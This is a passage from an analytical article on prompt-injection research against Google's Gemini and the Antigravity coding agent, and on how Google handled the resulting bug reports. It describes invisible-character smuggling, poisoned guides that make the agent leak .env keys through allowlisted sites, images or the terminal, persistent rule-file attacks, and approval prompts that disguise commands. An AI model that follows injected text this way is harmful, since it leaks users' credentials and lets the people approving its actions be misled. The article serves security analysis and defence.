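This is a defensible reading of the bounty's rules. The 2023 criteria required an injection that the victim cannot see and that changes the victim's account. FireTail's injection was invisible, but it changed the account only by adding a calendar event, which any invitation can do. The criterion about tools that inform decisions might have helped FireTail, since people decide which meetings to join based on what Gemini tells them, but a criterion that broad would cover almost every misleading summary. The 2025 rules would not clearly have helped either, because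 their phishing category covers HTML planted on Google's sites.

A reasonable engineering argument also supports Google's position. Anyone can already put visible lies in an invitation or bury an instruction deep in a long email, and Gemini may read that out too. Those attacks would still work if Google removed every tag character, and other invisible characters would remain. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, Rehberger shows that two of them are enough to encode any text as ones and zeros. On this view, Google should focus on controlling what Gemini does after reading hostile text, which would help however the text arrived.

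The usual defence against social engineering is to look carefully at the message, which the user can't do here. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes Google's position as leaving the responsibility with the end user, which might be fair for a suspicious email the user can read. But in FireTail's demonstration the calendar entry looked normal, and the false information came from Google's own assistant, which people have more reason to trust than a stranger's invitation.

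Invisible text also weakens the confirmations that Gemini requests before some risky actions. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* points out that someone may forward, copy or approve text without knowing that it contains instructions. A model can also write hidden characters into its own answers. If someone pastes such an answer into a document, any hidden instructions are copied too, and even a careful reader won't see them.

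Removing the characters is easier than most of the repairs Google has attempted. A few lines of ordinary code can delete everything in the tag block before the text reaches the model. This would be a deterministic control, unlike the content classifiers. It has a small drawback because some flag emoji use tag characters, according to *Ascii Smuggling* in the documentation for the security-testing tool garak. The Scottish flag, for example, is a black flag followed by invisible tags that spell a code for Scotland. If a filter removed the tags, Gemini would receive a plain black flag. A slightly more careful filter could keep the tags that form a valid flag and delete the rest.

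So the critics seem to be right about the filter, even if Google was right about the bounty. The filter would help people who compare Gemini's answer with the calendar, and security staff who search records for the cause of an incident. It would also remove an attack method that needs no skill. It would not stop prompt injection, and people who ask for a summary to avoid reading an email would gain little from having the instruction made visible. Google could have declined to pay FireTail and still removed the characters as routine maintenance.

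FireTail's next test, described in *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), gives some support to both sides. The testers hid text inside an emoji using variation selectors, a different set of invisible characters that normally control how a symbol looks. Gemini detected something odd about a smiley containing the word "hello" but could not read it. When also given a decoding rule, it followed a hidden instruction to print a harmless phrase. Grok did so on the second attempt, while ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not. A filter for tag characters would have missed this attack, as Google's defenders might expect. But the attack is much less stealthy because the testers had to supply the decoding rule in readable text. Tag characters are more dangerous because many models can read them without help.

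In September 2026 Microsoft reported a large phishing campaign that used tag characters to get past email filters rather than to instruct an AI. The senders put an invisible tag character in the middle of words such as "funding", so that the recipient saw the normal word but a filter searching for it might miss it. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that the campaign used hundreds of disposable web domains with finance-themed names. Deleting the tags before checking a message restores the original words, so email providers have a reason to remove them even if no AI assistant reads the mail. Google does not appear to have announced a filter that removes them for Gemini.

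## Why did Google list the Antigravity leaks as known issues?

On 18 November 2025, two months after FireTail's report, Google released Antigravity, an agentic IDE. Programmers write and run code in it, and its AI agent can also read files, run commands and browse the web. Researchers started reporting leaks almost at once. Within three days Google had a public page listing leaks and unwanted commands as known issues. Further reports would not earn a reward, although the attacks still worked.

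### What a coding agent can give away

A coding agent can leak more than the conversations and emails Bard could, because programmers often keep passwords and access keys for other systems in a file called .env inside the project folder. Someone who stole a cloud key from that file could copy a company's data or run up a bill on its account. During ordinary work, the agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as online documentation and bug reports.

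Antigravity also has more ways to leak data than a chatbot. Its agent can display images, fetch web pages, run terminal commands, open a browser, and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. Injected text might also make the agent run a harmful program on the user's computer. Bard did not pose this danger because it ran in a web page.

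Antigravity's default settings gave the agent a lot of freedom. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows that during setup Google recommended "Agent-assisted development", which let the agent decide when a person should review its plans. The terminal command setting was "Auto", which let the agent decide which commands to run without asking. A model that had just read hostile text could decide whether the user got a chance to stop it. Users could watch the agent work, but one of Antigravity's main attractions was a screen for running several agents at once in the background, so they might not be watching.

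Before opening a folder, Antigravity asked people whether they trusted whoever wrote the files in it. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) found that if they answered no, the agent never finished loading. In Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor on which Google built Antigravity, people can do most ordinary work in a folder they don't trust. In Antigravity they had to say yes to use the product's main features, so a yes was little evidence that they had checked the files.

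### A poisoned guide and a careless allowlist

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a programmer wants to connect an application to Oracle's business software and gives Antigravity the address of an online guide. An attacker has inserted hidden instructions partway through the guide, in one-point type, to collect code and credentials and open a web address that contains the collected data. Gemini, the model running the agent, treats these instructions as part of its task.

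Two protections should have stopped the leak. By default, Antigravity's file reader would not open anything named in .gitignore, a list of files that programmers keep out of shared code, and the .env file was on that list. But the rule did not cover the terminal, so Gemini printed the file there. The second protection was an allowlist of sites that the agent's browser could visit. Google's default list included webhook.site, a public service where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. The browser opened a webhook.site address containing the keys.

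The second mistake is much like the one in Bard's CSP, which also allowed a domain where outsiders could collect data. Google could fix both of Antigravity's mistakes by applying the file rule to the terminal and removing the site from the list. Neither fix requires Gemini to get better at recognising hostile text.

That would not have prevented every leak. The demonstration worked only if the user had turned on the browser tools, but PromptArmor says it found three other leaks that did not need them. In *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, Willison (2025) wondered whether an ordinary download command in the terminal would have worked just as well.

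### Five weaknesses, some of them inherited

Rehberger described five weaknesses a week after the launch, in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Some of them leaked data, and others let an attacker run commands, which is usually worse because a program on the user's computer can do anything the user can.

| Weakness | Possible harm |
|---|---|
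| The agent ran terminal commands without approval if it judged them safe | Command execution |
| MCP tools had no approval step | Leaks or command execution, depending on the tool |
| Gemini followed instructions in invisible Unicode tag characters | Either, with nothing for a person reading the code to notice |
| The tool for fetching web pages had no approval step | Leaks |
| The chat loaded images from outside servers | Leaks |

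In both leak tests, the agent read the .env file and sent its contents to an outside server. The command-execution test took more work because Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tend to refuse to download and run an untrusted script. Rehberger got around both models' refusals. He does not consider a refusal a security boundary, because it comes from the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

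Google based Antigravity on the code of Windsurf, an existing AI editor, after paying about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and published them that August. When he tried them in Antigravity, the image leak and the web-page leak both still worked. These leaks were therefore public three months before Google released Antigravity, though this does not prove that Google's security staff knew about them. Rehberger guesses that the launch caught the staff a bit off guard, which would fit with Google documenting the problems only after outsiders began to report them.

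### Known, intended or waiting for a fix?

Google warned new users during setup that the agent might leak data. The known-issues page on Bug Hunters, Google's site for security researchers, was more specific. Mindgard quotes its two entries. In the first, Google said that untrusted text could make the agent leak files from the user's computer. It explained that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement", which meant that only the model's own judgement protected them.

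In the second entry, Google said untrusted text could make the agent run commands when the terminal setting was "Auto" or the more permissive "Turbo". It asked researchers to report cases where automatic execution was "Off". Google also said it was working on fixes for the listed issues. According to Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*, it promised public updates as the fixes rolled out.

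But a researcher known as p1njc70r, who had reported the image leak, said that Google had flagged the report as "intended behavior". That is hard to reconcile with a promise to fix the same problem.

Google closed Mindgard's report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", but gave a different reason in the accompanying message, that it already knew about the issue. Checkmarx had received a similarly mismatched response to its Gemini report in October. The status may therefore mean little more than that the bounty team will not track the report, and the product team can still fix the issue. If so, Google's plans were consistent, but a researcher who saw only the status would reasonably conclude that no fix was coming.

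The message to Mindgard was also wrong by Google's own criteria. Mindgard had found that a file of rules inside a malicious project could make the agent change Antigravity's settings so that the attacker's program ran every time the editor started, even after the user reinstalled it. Mindgard argued that this was not prompt injection, because Antigravity treats such rules as trusted. That argument is rather weak, since a stranger can write the rules. Its other argument, that the attack worked with automatic execution off, is much better, because Google had asked for reports of such cases. Google reopened the ticket the day Mindgard objected, and four days later said it had passed the matter to the product team. It first judged the flaw not severe enough for a reward.

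By then Google had also widened the entry on leaks. The original text mentioned only Markdown, the channel in p1njc70r's report. On 25 November Mindgard noticed that the entry now covered "multiple vectors like Markdown, tool invocation, etc." and leaks "by other means". Under that wording, almost any leak through the main agent counted as a known issue, even if nobody had reported that channel before.

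PromptArmor did not report its findings privately, because Google had indicated that it already knew about the risk. That may have been a mistake, because Google's known-issues page excluded Antigravity's browser agent, and PromptArmor's demonstration sent the keys out through that agent. Willison read the page as covering injections through the browser agent, but the wording Mindgard quotes does not support that reading. Google could still have replied that the injection itself happened in the main agent and was therefore a known issue.

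### Was it reasonable to launch with known leaks?

There is a decent case for publishing the list. Any honest description of a coding agent has to include the risk that hostile text may steer it. A public list gives users that information and saves researchers from spending time on problems Google has already heard about. Researchers could also see from it which problems Google did want reported, such as commands that ran even when automatic execution was off.

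This argument justifies listing the leaks more than it justifies launching Antigravity with them. Google could not have removed the underlying weakness in the model, but it could have closed several of the leak channels before launch, as it had already done with image leaks in its other products. Rehberger called the repairs Antigravity needed "relatively simple bug fixes" and advised developers to consider other editors until Google made them. The entry on leaks grouped these open channels with the general difficulty of prompt injection, which made them look less avoidable than they were.

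The warning was also hard to act on. Users could keep sensitive data away from the agent or check everything it did, but PromptArmor thought it "extremely implausible" that they would, because Google encouraged them to run several agents unsupervised. Willison offers the more practical suggestion of giving a coding agent only keys to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

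Listing a whole class of leaks as known also gives researchers less incentive to report a new one privately, since they expect no payment and have no particular reason to wait for a fix. PromptArmor published its findings without reporting them privately first, so attackers could read about the permissive allowlist as soon as Google could. Users could read about it too, and the general risk was already public, but a private report might have given Google time to remove webhook.site from the allowlist before anyone else knew it was there.

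### What Google changed in 2026

Google did fix a flaw in Antigravity's file-search tool that let injected text run code, and gave a reward for the report, 52 days after receiving it, according to Lisichkin (2026) in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*. The attack worked with automatic execution off, which may be why Google treated it as a bug. It also worked in Secure Mode, a stricter setting that does not seem to have existed at launch. According to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*, this mode runs commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment), limits network access and stops the agent from writing outside the project folder.

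In March 2026, ndevtk's *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* pointed out that the agent could change a trusted project's .vscode folder, which holds editor settings, without asking, and that this could lead to code running. The post still cited the known-issues page and its request for reports. Google's version 2.1.1, released on 22 June, dealt with that folder. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications*, the agent must now ask before it opens .vscode if strict mode is on.

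The image leak still worked seven months after Google had listed it. On 17 June, Odson and Morris (2026) published a test in *Faking the Pipeline* for 0din, a bug bounty for AI products. They hid instructions in a web page's title, which appears only in the browser tab, and told Antigravity to do what the page said. The agent read a secret key from the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs can look up, and put it in an image address. When the chat loaded the image, it sent the key to their server. The test is slightly artificial, because the rest of the page was blank and few people would tell an agent to obey a blank page, but it does show that the chat still loaded images from a stranger's server.

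Antigravity had asked for approval before doing this, but its request described the action as creating a "visual debug token" and did not mention the command or the server. The user agreed. Odson and Morris conclude that an approval step protects people only if it shows the real command and destination. They add that vendors have begun to classify such leaks as expected behaviour, but they include no reply from Google about this one.

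Their point about approvals matters because most of Google's other changes in 2026 have the user approve more actions. *Google Antigravity*, an independent guide, lists "Review-driven development", in which the agent frequently asks for review, as the recommended setting. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* tells readers to choose it, which suggests it may not already be selected. In July Google made a review mode the default in Antigravity's command-line version. That mode pauses before the agent changes a file and shows the exact lines, which stops the agent from disguising an edit with a friendly description but does nothing about images.

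The browser also has more checks. In Antigravity 2.0, the 2026 version, the browser agent asks permission before it starts, and users can set allowed and blocked web addresses and choose the available MCP tools for each project. Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes the default allowlist as optional. The user has to approve any visit to an unlisted site, and Google's list of dangerous sites overrides anything the user has allowed. These checks would probably stop PromptArmor's attack if webhook.site is no longer on the default list and the user reads the approval request.

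Protection for .env files is meant to be stricter, and the command-line version has a rule that the agent must ask before reading one. In *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, another thread on Google's forum, a user reported that the agent had read the file without asking when it had general permission to read the project folder. The person who replied could not reproduce this. It is only one user's account, but it is much like PromptArmor's complaint that a rule for one file failed because the agent had broader access by another route. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* also shows sandboxing switched off in the settings, so users who want it have to turn it on.

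Google doesn't say in any of its Antigravity guides that either listed issue is closed. The new settings reduce the risk of unwanted commands for people who use them, but anyone who lets the agent run commands freely still relies on it to avoid unwanted ones. Odson and Morris succeeded in leaking data in the most recent public test.
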